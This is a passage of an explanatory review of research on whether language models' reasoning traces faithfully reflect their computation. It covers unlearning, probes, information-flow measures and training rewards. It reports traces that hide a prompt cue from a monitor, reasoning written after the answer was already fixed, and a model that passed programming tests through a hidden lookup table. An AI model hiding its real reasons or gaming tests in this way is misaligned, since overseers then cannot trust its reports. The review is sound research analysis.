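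If Qwen3-4B's traces had still provided 51% of the possible gain after GLP training, the lower ceiling alone would have accounted for 7.6 of the roughly 9.5 points lost, or 80%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues made this calculation for all 11 falls. The lower ceiling accounted for between 24% and 80% of the loss, and for more than half in eight of the falls. So instability was usually the main cause, but for Qwen3-4B with L1's two shorter targets, about three quarters of the loss came from something else.

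Some of the training also made the models less capable, which might have made them less stable. Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to 67% with the 3,000-token target. But Qwen3-4B became less stable with GLP even though its maths accuracy held up, so reduced ability is not the whole explanation.

### The diabetes questions

The largest fall that Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe was on the diabetes dataset. The original Olmo answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and glucose was the deciding factor given in its traces. A reader of one trace could predict nearly all of its answers. The model's stability was 99.4% and its gain 76.7%.

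After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, the model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Stability fell to 83.5% and the gain to 11.8%. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

On other datasets, the training increased both the models' stability and the gain. For predictions of whether bank customers would open a term deposit, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's stability from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its gain by around 20 points. For predictions of breast cancer recurrence, Qwen3-8B's stability rose from 84.2% to between 90% and 95%, and its gain by 10 to 19 points.

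The traces were least useful when the model's answer changed between the two questions. In those cases, reading the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, though a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10. Training the models to be brief lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. The gains for the original models must therefore have come from questions where the answer stayed the same. This fits the idea that explanations mainly lead predictors to expect no change.

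In one example, two patients differed only in their genetic risk. Olmo answered no for the patient with low risk and yes for the one with medium risk. In its trace for the low-risk patient, it had set genetic risk aside and called glucose "the main determinant". Without that trace, all three predictors correctly guessed that Olmo would answer yes for the medium-risk patient, but after reading it they guessed no.

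### Predicting answers and detecting influences

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a form of hint test on the trained models. A monitor read only the trace and judged whether a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1, combining how often it detected a real influence with how often it correctly reported none.

When the cue was the user's political or personal preference, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. Even short traces often began by summarising the user's views. On medical questions with a cue such as the supposed opinion of colleagues, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target lost more than 0.2. The monitor found no use of the cue in 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues but presented their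 opinion as confirming its own conclusion.

So a trace can become less useful for predicting the model's other answers while remaining useful for telling whether a particular cue influenced the answer it accompanies. A single sentence can disclose a cue, but predicting a medical judgement may require knowing how the model weighs eight or more features.

### Whether an unstable model is unfaithful

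Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe the drop in the gain as a drop in faithfulness, but accept that the trace may still identify the factor the model relies on most. That seems right for the diabetes questions, where the model's chance of answering yes still rose with glucose, from a quarter to a half to 91%. The traces showed fairly well what influenced the model, but were a poor guide to how strictly it would follow the rule.

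Suppose a model answering the pen question calculates the total in 88 runs out of 100 and copies a friend's wrong figure of £32 in the other 12, and that each trace accurately describes what the model did. Every trace is then faithful, but a predictor who reads one of them will still be wrong about at least 12% of the model's future answers to the question.

Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful model would mention its uncertainty, and write that they never see this. One of their own examples comes close, though. When both outcomes killed five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily". Their method can't check whether that was true, because this would require asking the same question many times. Expecting a model to state its uncertainty in one trace is also demanding, because how often its answer would change depends on all the other traces it might have written.

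A better test would keep one trace fixed and sample several answers from it. If the answers vary, something the trace leaves out is affecting them. If they vary only when the model writes a new trace, each trace could be an accurate record of its own run. The stability figures from Lewis-Lim and colleagues combine these two kinds of variation. A low gain in an unstable model is therefore a good reason not to use its traces to predict its other answers, but only weak evidence that the traces misdescribe the runs that produced them.

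### What accurate prediction leaves unknown

A false trace can also pass this test, because it can still support perfect predictions. The copying model would pass with trace A if its friend always got the sum right. Zaman and Srivastava similarly note that a trace that omits a cue in the prompt may still let an observer reproduce the model's prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure how useful explanations are, which is safer than treating it as a measure of faithfulness.

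More varied questions would catch more of these cases, but they can't tell apart processes that always give the same answers as each other, such as multiplying and adding repeatedly. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, "but that is not how most humans multiply". The sticks find 12 × 3 by adding two lengths.

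Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma 3 27B, when explaining a script, misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in one of 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the error, and it helps a reader predict what other names would do. It doesn't show how the names affected the computation, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are claims about behaviour only.

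Oh and Jin (2026) make a parallel argument about models of natural phenomena in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model can reliably predict a phenomenon without working the same way, and making its predictions more accurate doesn't settle whether it does. Evidence about how the phenomenon works has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on the phenomenon itself. If a trace is like such a model and the language model's computation is like the phenomenon, the corresponding experiments would have to intervene on that computation.

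## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can experiment on an open model's computation by reading and changing its parameters (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes on each run). These experiments can show that an answer depends on a fact stored in the model, or that the answer was predictable long before the trace reached it. None of them fully explains how a large model gets from a question to an answer.

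### Unlearning a step

When researchers delete or change a line of a trace, the model may simply recall the missing information. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, removed the information from the model instead of from the text:

1. Have the model write a trace and an answer, then split the trace into sentences.
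2. Train the model briefly to make one sentence less probable. This training changes only the parameters that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and it targets content words so that the model doesn't forget how to write out reasoning in general.
3. Ask the question again, without a trace. If the answer changes, the sentence counts as faithful.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next sentence. The trace counts as faithful if any of its sentences does.

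On the pen question, a model that calculates should change its answer after unlearning "12 × 3 = 36", while the model that copies should still answer £30. Arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts, so Tutek and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions about science, sport and general knowledge. They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 71% of traces from Llama 3.2 3B were faithful, compared with 22% from Microsoft's Phi-3 mini. These were the highest and lowest figures in the study. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, unlearning changed the answer more often than planting an error in the trace did. For Llama 3 8B on a set of science questions, unlearning changed the answer 40% of the time and a planted error changed it 16% of the time. A planted-error test can therefore miss cases in which the model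 relies on the content of its trace.

Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. An answer may survive because the unlearning failed, or because the model had another valid route to it. But the figures could also be too high. A sentence such as "so the answer is B" counts as a step, and making it less probable may turn the model away from B whatever its reasons were. Unlearning also does some accidental damage. For Llama on StrategyQA, each unlearned sentence changed about 3% of the answers to other questions from the same set. A trace had about five sentences, so accidents alone might change the answer in roughly 15% of cases if they were independent. For Phi-3 mini the same estimate gives 9%, which is a large part of its 22%. (Some of the other questions needed the same facts, so the true accident rate is probably lower.)

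The test also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which leaves out the questions where writing the trace changed the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava applied it to traces that didn't mention a hint, it could assess only those where the model also chose the hinted option without writing a trace.

### Answers that form before the trace ends

A model may settle on an answer early and go on writing as if it were still undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They stopped each trace at many points and tried to find the model's final answer in three ways:

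- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicted the answer from the model's activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer that the trace had indicated, or replied that there was none yet.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the datasets, Boppana and colleagues measured how much the reader's rate of improvement differed from the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions its text and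 its activations revealed the answer at different rates.

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the trace began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below it.

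Boppana and colleagues call such traces performative and class them as unfaithful. That label fits the remark about needing to recall the term, but not necessarily everything that followed. Someone who is 90% sure may still have a reason to check the other options. A model might also work out the answer internally and then accurately write down how. In both cases, the trace leaves out the model's early confidence, but its steps may be true.

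Signs of hesitation were partly genuine. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred 4.5 times per 100 steps in ordinary traces and 2.0 times in those where the probe was confident throughout. The paper's abstract overstates this difference by saying they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The text and the probe's prediction also did not reliably change together. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write a reconsideration after the probe's prediction had shifted, whereas gpt-oss tended to write one before. These patterns changed when the researchers used a different time window.

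Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for early answers in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-word probabilities. At each step, they checked whether the probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied more between benchmarks than between models, and fell to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

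Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into overlapping types, and 58.0% were "confabulated steps", where the probability of the correct answer hardly changed from one step to the next. They interpret these as text written after the model had committed to an answer. But a step would also count as confabulated if the answer had already appeared in the text while its probability stayed low. That might be why 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", where the probability settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. The method also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so it can't detect an early commitment to a wrong one.

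Changing the text provides better evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced purely confabulated steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy more. Much of the confabulated text was therefore unnecessary for reaching the correct answer, whether or not the answer was already fixed when the model wrote it.

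Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where writing a trace raised accuracy more (r = −0.42 across 35 model-benchmark pairs). This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that traces track the probe better on harder questions. But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not significant, so it is weak evidence against that finding.

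### Blocking the path from question to answer

An answer can depend on the question through the trace or directly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three conditions that a faithful trace should meet. P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the trace leaves little doubt about the answer.
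- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so once the trace is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose the copying model copies the friend's £30 and writes trace A. The trace leaves no doubt about the answer, and the prompt adds no further information, so the first two conditions hold. Only necessity fails, because the model would still answer £30 if someone altered the multiplication.

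Meeting all three conditions is not enough for faithfulness, because a hint can affect the answer through a trace that does not disclose it. If the friend's £32 leads a model to write trace B and follow its working, the trace meets all three conditions without mentioning the friend. Faithfulness also does not strictly require necessity, for the reasons given earlier.

To test completeness, Jia and colleagues stop the model from looking back at the prompt while it produces the answer, and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change:

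KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the trace works out £30 but the model answers £32 with probability 0.9 and £30 with probability 0.1. If blocking the prompt reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, and the trace has failed to carry something that mattered. For necessity, they block the trace instead:

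KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ).

A second pair of measures uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. The prompt's share of this sensitivity should be low, and the trace's share should be high. Like CC-SHAP, these measures divide influence among tokens, but they include the tokens of the trace.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Judge models classified 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces as acknowledging the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec clearly separated the two models but ranked them in the wrong order.

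One possible reason is that the hint stays in the prompt when the trace is blocked. A model that openly follows a hint in its trace might also follow it without the trace, and KL-Nec would then be low. KL-DE measured the prompt's direct influence poorly in a model that had become nearly certain of its answers, because the score varied with the small amount of uncertainty left. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

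The evidence for those measures is suggestive but weak. Only two models were ranked, so a measure had an even chance of getting the order right by luck, and the ranking used for comparison itself came from a hint test. The gradient shares add up sensitivity over all the tokens in each part, so a longer trace could get a larger share simply because it has more tokens. Blocking the prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the written words either, because the model read the prompt while writing the trace, and its activations at those positions can carry information that isn't in the words.

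Training experiments give some further support. Gemma 3 4B learned to pass programming tests by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table, and after ordinary reinforcement learning its traces almost never revealed this. Three of four modified training methods made the trick appear in the traces much more often and also lowered the prompt's share of the sensitivity. But the modifications were designed to strengthen the path through the trace, so improvement on measures of that path is less surprising.

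### Whether a reader can pick out the steps that matter

If a readable, logical trace shows what mattered, a good reader should be able to point to the steps that led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by measuring each step's effect on where the model ended up. They had the model continue from the same point 50 times and counted how often it reached the trace's final answer. They then did the same from just after the next step. The step's effect, or advantage, is the difference:

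advantage = P(same final answer | trace including the step) − P(same final answer | trace before the step).

A step counts as consequential if it very probably changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points and the change lasted. Du and colleagues pooled the samples from neighbouring steps because 50 samples at a time are too few to detect a change that large.

The main data came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, run with thinking mode off. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 180 maths problems, from school to competition level. In the smallest model's responses, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%.

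In one geometry solution, the model suggests at one step that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and at another that the error is in the coordinates of point A. The steps look similar, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

The readers in this experiment were language models. Each received the question, the target answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's effect on a scale from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the steps rated most important really are consequential. Guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect reader would score only about 0.6 because the measured effects are noisy. The best reader, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065.

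Du and colleagues then trained readers on labelled examples. These did better, but mostly on responses with wrong answers:

| Trained readers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Score of a perfect reader | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Share of the top-rated 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 8–16% | 55–60% |

The scores may be higher on wrong answers because the step most often consequential in those responses was the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to find. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often came up with the wrong answer at the very end instead of reaching it through the earlier steps. Trace E has this pattern.

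Correct responses are the more interesting case because readers are most tempted to assume that a sound solution's logical structure matches its causal structure. The readers' poor scores on these responses are strong evidence against using the text to find the turning points, but weaker evidence that the traces were unfaithful. If a model reaches £30 on the pen question in 49 of 50 attempts, no step can raise its chance of reaching that answer by more than 2 percentage points. The line "12 × 3 = 36" would then count as unimportant, even if changing 36 to 38 would change the answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and have no advantage.

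Tutek and colleagues had people rate how well each of 100 reasoning steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much unlearning the step lowered that answer's probability. Excluding steps whose unlearning raised the probability increased the correlation to 0.27. People's judgments of how well a step supports an answer are apparently a poor guide to how much the model relies on that step.

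Du and colleagues also ran a hint test on 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included an expert's opinion, this fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The opinion usually settled the outcome before the trace began, so a step that mentioned the expert disclosed the hint but seldom changed the outcome.

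The method provides limited evidence of early commitment because each continuation contains a whole new stretch of reasoning. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that more of the problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the result shows that the model would reliably solve these problems with a trace, whereas a probe or a forced answer tests whether the answer is available without one.

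### A small model with a known procedure

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which procedure the trace ought to describe. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoided this problem by training tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a task with a single intermediate step. The pen question happens to have the right form:

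12 × 3 − 6 → 36 − 6 → 30

The networks had three layers and learned from two million such lines. All numbers were between 0 and 96, and the arithmetic wrapped around to 0 after 96. Wang and colleagues corrupted some lines at random, replacing one of the first two numbers in the question with probability ε₁ and the product in the middle with probability ε₂. The final answer stayed correct for the original question, so a line with a corrupted product looks like trace C: 12 × 3 − 6 → 38 − 6 → 30.

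A network can learn to predict the last number in two ways. It can reason stepwise, by subtracting 6 from whatever product is written, or it can skip the step and calculate the answer directly from the question. Planting an error in the written product distinguishes the two, because it changes only the stepwise network's answer.

With clean training data, the networks learned to reason stepwise, although the shortcut also gives perfect predictions. They still did so when the products contained a little noise. Once that noise passed a threshold, which depended on the noise in the questions, they increasingly ignored the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute the initial preference to simplicity, since the stepwise rule involves one operation and the shortcut two. In support of this, networks tolerated more noise before switching when the question contained three operations.

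The method could also change during training. With ε₁ at 1% and ε₂ at 10%, a network first learned the format and then reasoned step by step. It then entered a mixed phase, in which it spread its predictions almost evenly over all the numbers whenever the question and the written step disagreed. Finally, it learned to skip the step. When both noise levels were 10%, the network stayed in the mixed phase. Wang and colleagues see the uncertainty in that phase as an early form of self-checking, and they found that the network's activations distinguished consistent lines from contradictory ones most sharply around then.

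Inconsistency and unfaithfulness rose together in these experiments because they had the same cause. When a step-skipping network writes a wrong product, it still gives the right answer, and the mismatch shows that it didn't use the written product. But the networks wrote wrong products partly because Wang and colleagues sampled their outputs at random. A step-skipping network that always chose the most probable number would probably write both the product and the answer correctly. Its traces would then be consistent and valid at every step, even though the written product had no effect on the answer.

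The same incentive could well exist for large models. If their training data contain wrong steps followed by right answers, they can predict the answers better by relying less on the steps. Wu and colleagues found such flawed solutions in one large training set. The thresholds are unlikely to be the same for large models, because the errors in real solutions are not random numbers and large models have learned a great deal before they see these solutions. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, which most reasoning models undergo, to future work.

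The network could skip the step here because even three layers were enough to do the whole calculation at once. As explained earlier, a large model is likely to do this only on easy questions. Even for these small networks, the experiment shows only whether the answer depends on the written 36 or on the original 12 and 3, not how the network subtracts the 6.

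## Evidence from training: whether fewer hallucinations help

Training a model to hallucinate less sounds like a way to improve its traces, but the result depends on what "hallucination" means. Papers use the word for several faults:

- **A false claim about the world.** The trace gives the price of a pen as £2 when the shop charges £3.
- **A claim that the supplied documents don't support.** The question describes a £6 voucher and the trace uses £8.
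- **A false account of the model's own reasoning.** The trace presents £30 as the result of a multiplication when the model copied it from the friend.

Removing false or unsupported claims should make more steps valid, because a step with the wrong price or a misread voucher is invalid. But a check against documents may miss "12 × 3 = 38", because no document states the product of 12 and 3. A trace that omits the voucher may also contain no false claim to remove.

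The same training could leave false accounts of reasoning uncorrected, because a reward for true or supported statements would give the maximum score to the copying model's trace A.

Training a model to hallucinate less could still improve faithfulness indirectly. Suppose a model answers from memory and then invents reasons, and training penalises the invented reasons. The model might start basing its answers on the documents, which would make its trace a better record of how it reached the answer. But it might also keep answering from memory and get better at finding real passages to cite. Both changes would increase the reward, and they could produce the same text.

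### Rewarding supported sentences

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding only the final answer makes models hallucinate more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1 answered truthfully 45% of the time, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's large-scale reasoning training. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three of their tests. Some of the largest gaps may also have causes other than hallucination. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 12% on HaluEval, where the task is to pick the accurate answer from two options. Random guessing would score about 50%, so many of the model's responses probably failed for another reason, such as not giving a usable choice.

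Li and Ng's explanation is that feedback on the answer alone is too sparse. If a model is right with probability p and is rewarded only when it is right, the variance of the training signal divided by the square of its mean is (1 − p)/p. That is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01. This is a good reason to expect erratic learning on hard questions, but it doesn't explain why the errors should be false statements.

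Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), also scores each sentence of the trace. A checking model gives a sentence 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a trace with N sentences is

R = R_answer + (1/N) Σⱼ R_factuality(zⱼ),

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and zⱼ is the j-th sentence. Suppose a trace for the pen question has four sentences. Two agree with the question, one gives the voucher as £8, and one is "Let me think." The factuality term is (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25, so the trace earns 1.25 if its answer is right. FSPO also makes the £8 sentence less likely in future even if the response as a whole scored well.

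Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 questions with accompanying Wikipedia passages. The base version of Qwen improved from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 36% to 76% on MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning could account for part of these gains, because the comparison is with the model before this training. But FSPO also did better on HaluEval and MATH-500 than training on the same data with a reward for the answer alone, and its traces had higher factuality scores at a similar length.

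Li and Ng describe the resulting traces as faithful, but they measured truthful answers, maths accuracy and support from the evidence. On maths problems, the model received only the ordinary reward for its answer, so the higher MATH-500 score doesn't show that checking steps made the mathematics more valid.

### Two methods called FaithRL

Two papers from February 2026 use the name FaithRL for different methods. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" to mean grounding. They train small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text. If the final answer is wrong, their method penalises the whole trace. If it is right, each sentence earns 1 if the text supports it and −1 if it doesn't. A model could collect this reward by repeating true but useless sentences, so they subtract a penalty for near-duplicates. They also cut a trace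 at its first unsupported sentence and have the model continue again from there, so that training can compare the two continuations.

Training lowered the rate of unsupported sentences in reasoning traces for questions about news articles. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the rate fell from 21% to 8% in traces with correct answers and from 41% to 14% in traces with wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8% to 5% and from 20% to 11%, respectively. A different model from the one used in training judged the sentences, so the gains do not come only from fitting the judge used in training.

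When only the answer was rewarded, the smaller model's answers became better supported during training, but its traces became worse. The trace measure is strict because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole trace. Before training, only 6% of this model's traces passed, although 67% of its answers were supported. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39% of traces passed.

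Nie and colleagues also took unsupported claims from traces with correct answers, had GPT-5.2 write five new questions for each case, and kept the question that caused the most errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of the kept questions, a rate inflated by this selection. If a model repeats a false claim when asked about it directly, the claim in its trace may accurately record how the model had interpreted the article. The step is then unfaithful in Nie and colleagues' sense but possibly faithful to the model's computation, which is why grounding and faithfulness need separate names.

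In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from several documents. They use "hallucination" to mean giving a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", and "faithfulness" to mean using the evidence the question requires. Some questions lack a necessary document, and the correct answer to those is "I don't know".

The reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it was right at rate x₀ and wrong at rate y₀, a correct answer scores y₀, a needless refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −x₀. Before training, Llama was right on 54.1% of the questions in one dataset and wrong on 32.8%. At those rates, guessing on an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.541 / (0.541 + 0.328), or about 62%. A second part of the method checks each step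 against the required evidence. It reinforces only the supported steps of a good response and penalises only the unsupported steps of a bad one.

During training, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51% to 83%, while a reward for the answer alone produced no meaningful improvement. But the step check reduced wrong answers less than the new answer reward did. Qwen gave 14.4% wrong answers when trained on correctness alone, 8.8% with the new answer reward, and 7.3% with the step check added. A model can hallucinate less in this sense just by declining to guess, without changing how it reasons. When Gui and colleagues added the step check, it also helped to recover correct answers, which rose from 79.8% to 82.4%.

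Gui and colleagues also came closest to testing whether training on grounded steps improves step validity elsewhere. They took models trained on the document questions and had a language model compare each sentence of the models' maths solutions with a reference solution. On GSM8K, the figure for matching steps in correctly answered problems was 68.3%, compared with 52.3% after training on answers alone. Accuracy was 14.6 points higher. Across GSM8K and MATH-500 together, the share of all steps that matched was only 6.5 points higher, so much of the 16-point difference may come from more correct answers. Comparing solutions with a single reference can also reject valid steps from a different method.

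The two papers also tested FSPO, with mixed results. Nie and colleagues found that it raised the share of supported answers by about 3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by less than half a point for two Qwen3 models. In Gui and colleagues' tests, FSPO reduced Llama's wrong answers from 30% to 12% but increased Qwen's from 16% to 18%. These results suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the task. They don't contradict Li and Ng's original results, which were based on different questions and measures.

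### Answers from memory with citations added

The worry that a model may answer first and look for support afterwards applies especially to models that search for their own evidence. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. They give the example of a model that recommends the right heart drug but claims the drug cuts the number of events by 38%, when the trial it cites found 14%.

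Chen and colleagues started with a model trained to imitate well-supported examples. Reinforcement learning on the answer alone raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation or an unsupportive one rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A combined quality score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5, because it averaged measures of factual support with correctness and consistency. Chen and colleagues then rewarded a correct answer only if every claim cited a passage that supported it. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%.

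Chen and colleagues attribute the earlier rise to the model answering from memory and filling in a justification. This explanation fits the results, but they measured only whether the cited passages supported the claims. They could have tested it by changing a retrieved passage and checking whether the answer changed. The same test would show whether the final model bases its answers on the passages or only cites them better.

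The effect of rewarding answers alone differed across these studies. In the table, the first two rows count something desirable and the others count faults:

| Model and measure | Before | Answer reward only | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 1.5B model: supported answers | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B: supported answers | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Gui and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answers | 30% | 16% | 10% |
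| Gui and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B: wrong answers | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B: unsupported claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

So reinforcement learning on answers does not always increase hallucination, even when hallucination is measured by grounding. The full methods did best in every row. Neither these results nor Li and Ng's come from tests of whether the stated reasoning is faithful to the model's computation. Nie and colleagues looked for the sentences that mattered most to the answer, but only to check whether the article supported them.

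### Rewarding correct calculations

A reward for correct steps targets step validity more directly than a reward for supported ones. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two extremes of rewarding every step and rewarding only the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for very long traces. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards. Accuracy in this table comes from 1,319 questions, and the other columns from 45:

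| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference | Average difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33% | 56% | 79% | 3.0 steps |
| Answer only | 54% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 steps |
| Steps only | 64% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 steps |

The steps-only model gave the most correct answers but had the fewest valid traces, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in its long solutions. According to the abstract, the steps-only reward led to higher step validity and lengths closer to the reference solutions, but the paper's results show the opposite for both.

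These figures are too uncertain to rank the rewards. Each result comes from a single training run, and the difference between 56% and 60% valid is about two traces. The validity measure also covers both contradictions and unsupported jumps, so it mixes internal consistency with step validity. But the results show how a reward for individual steps can fail to produce a sound chain. Palandye and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues that found considerably fewer reasoning errors with step-level supervision than with training on answers alone. The poor result here may therefore have more to do with this reward and this small model than with step supervision in general.

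### When the trace and the answer drift apart

Accuracy and internal consistency can also move in opposite directions. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the trace and the answer, but state that they do not test whether the trace reflects the model's internal decision process.

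They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on questions about counting and the positions of objects, and in some runs added geometry problems. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the content of the trace did not affect the reward. At intervals, another language model checked whether the conclusion of each trace matched the answer that followed. Accuracy rose during training, while the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally fell. Correct answers contradicted by their own traces must therefore have become a larger share of responses. To use invented numbers, if accuracy rose from 70% to 75% and the share that was both correct and consistent fell from 65% to 60%, contradicted correct answers would have gone from 5% to 15% of all responses. The results varied a great deal between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between training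 datasets.

Another of their experiments suggests why the drift reduced accuracy so little. They prompted five existing vision-language reasoning models to skip their reasoning on five sets of questions. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of the 25 combinations and rose by at least that much in the other two. When the answer barely depends on the trace, rewarding correct answers does little to make the trace agree with them.

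Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added correct and misleading captions and openings to some of the training examples. This made the model much better at ignoring misleading captions, but agreement between trace and answer still declined. They then rewarded the model only if the answer was correct and the trace supported it. This helped to preserve agreement. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and openings, the model learned to rely on them and did not learn to tell good ones from bad ones, because following a correct one was the easiest way to get the full reward.

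Rewarding agreement therefore seems to improve internal consistency, at least in simple conditions. However, a model that recognises the answer immediately could still earn the full reward by writing an argument for it afterwards.

### Training for faithfulness itself

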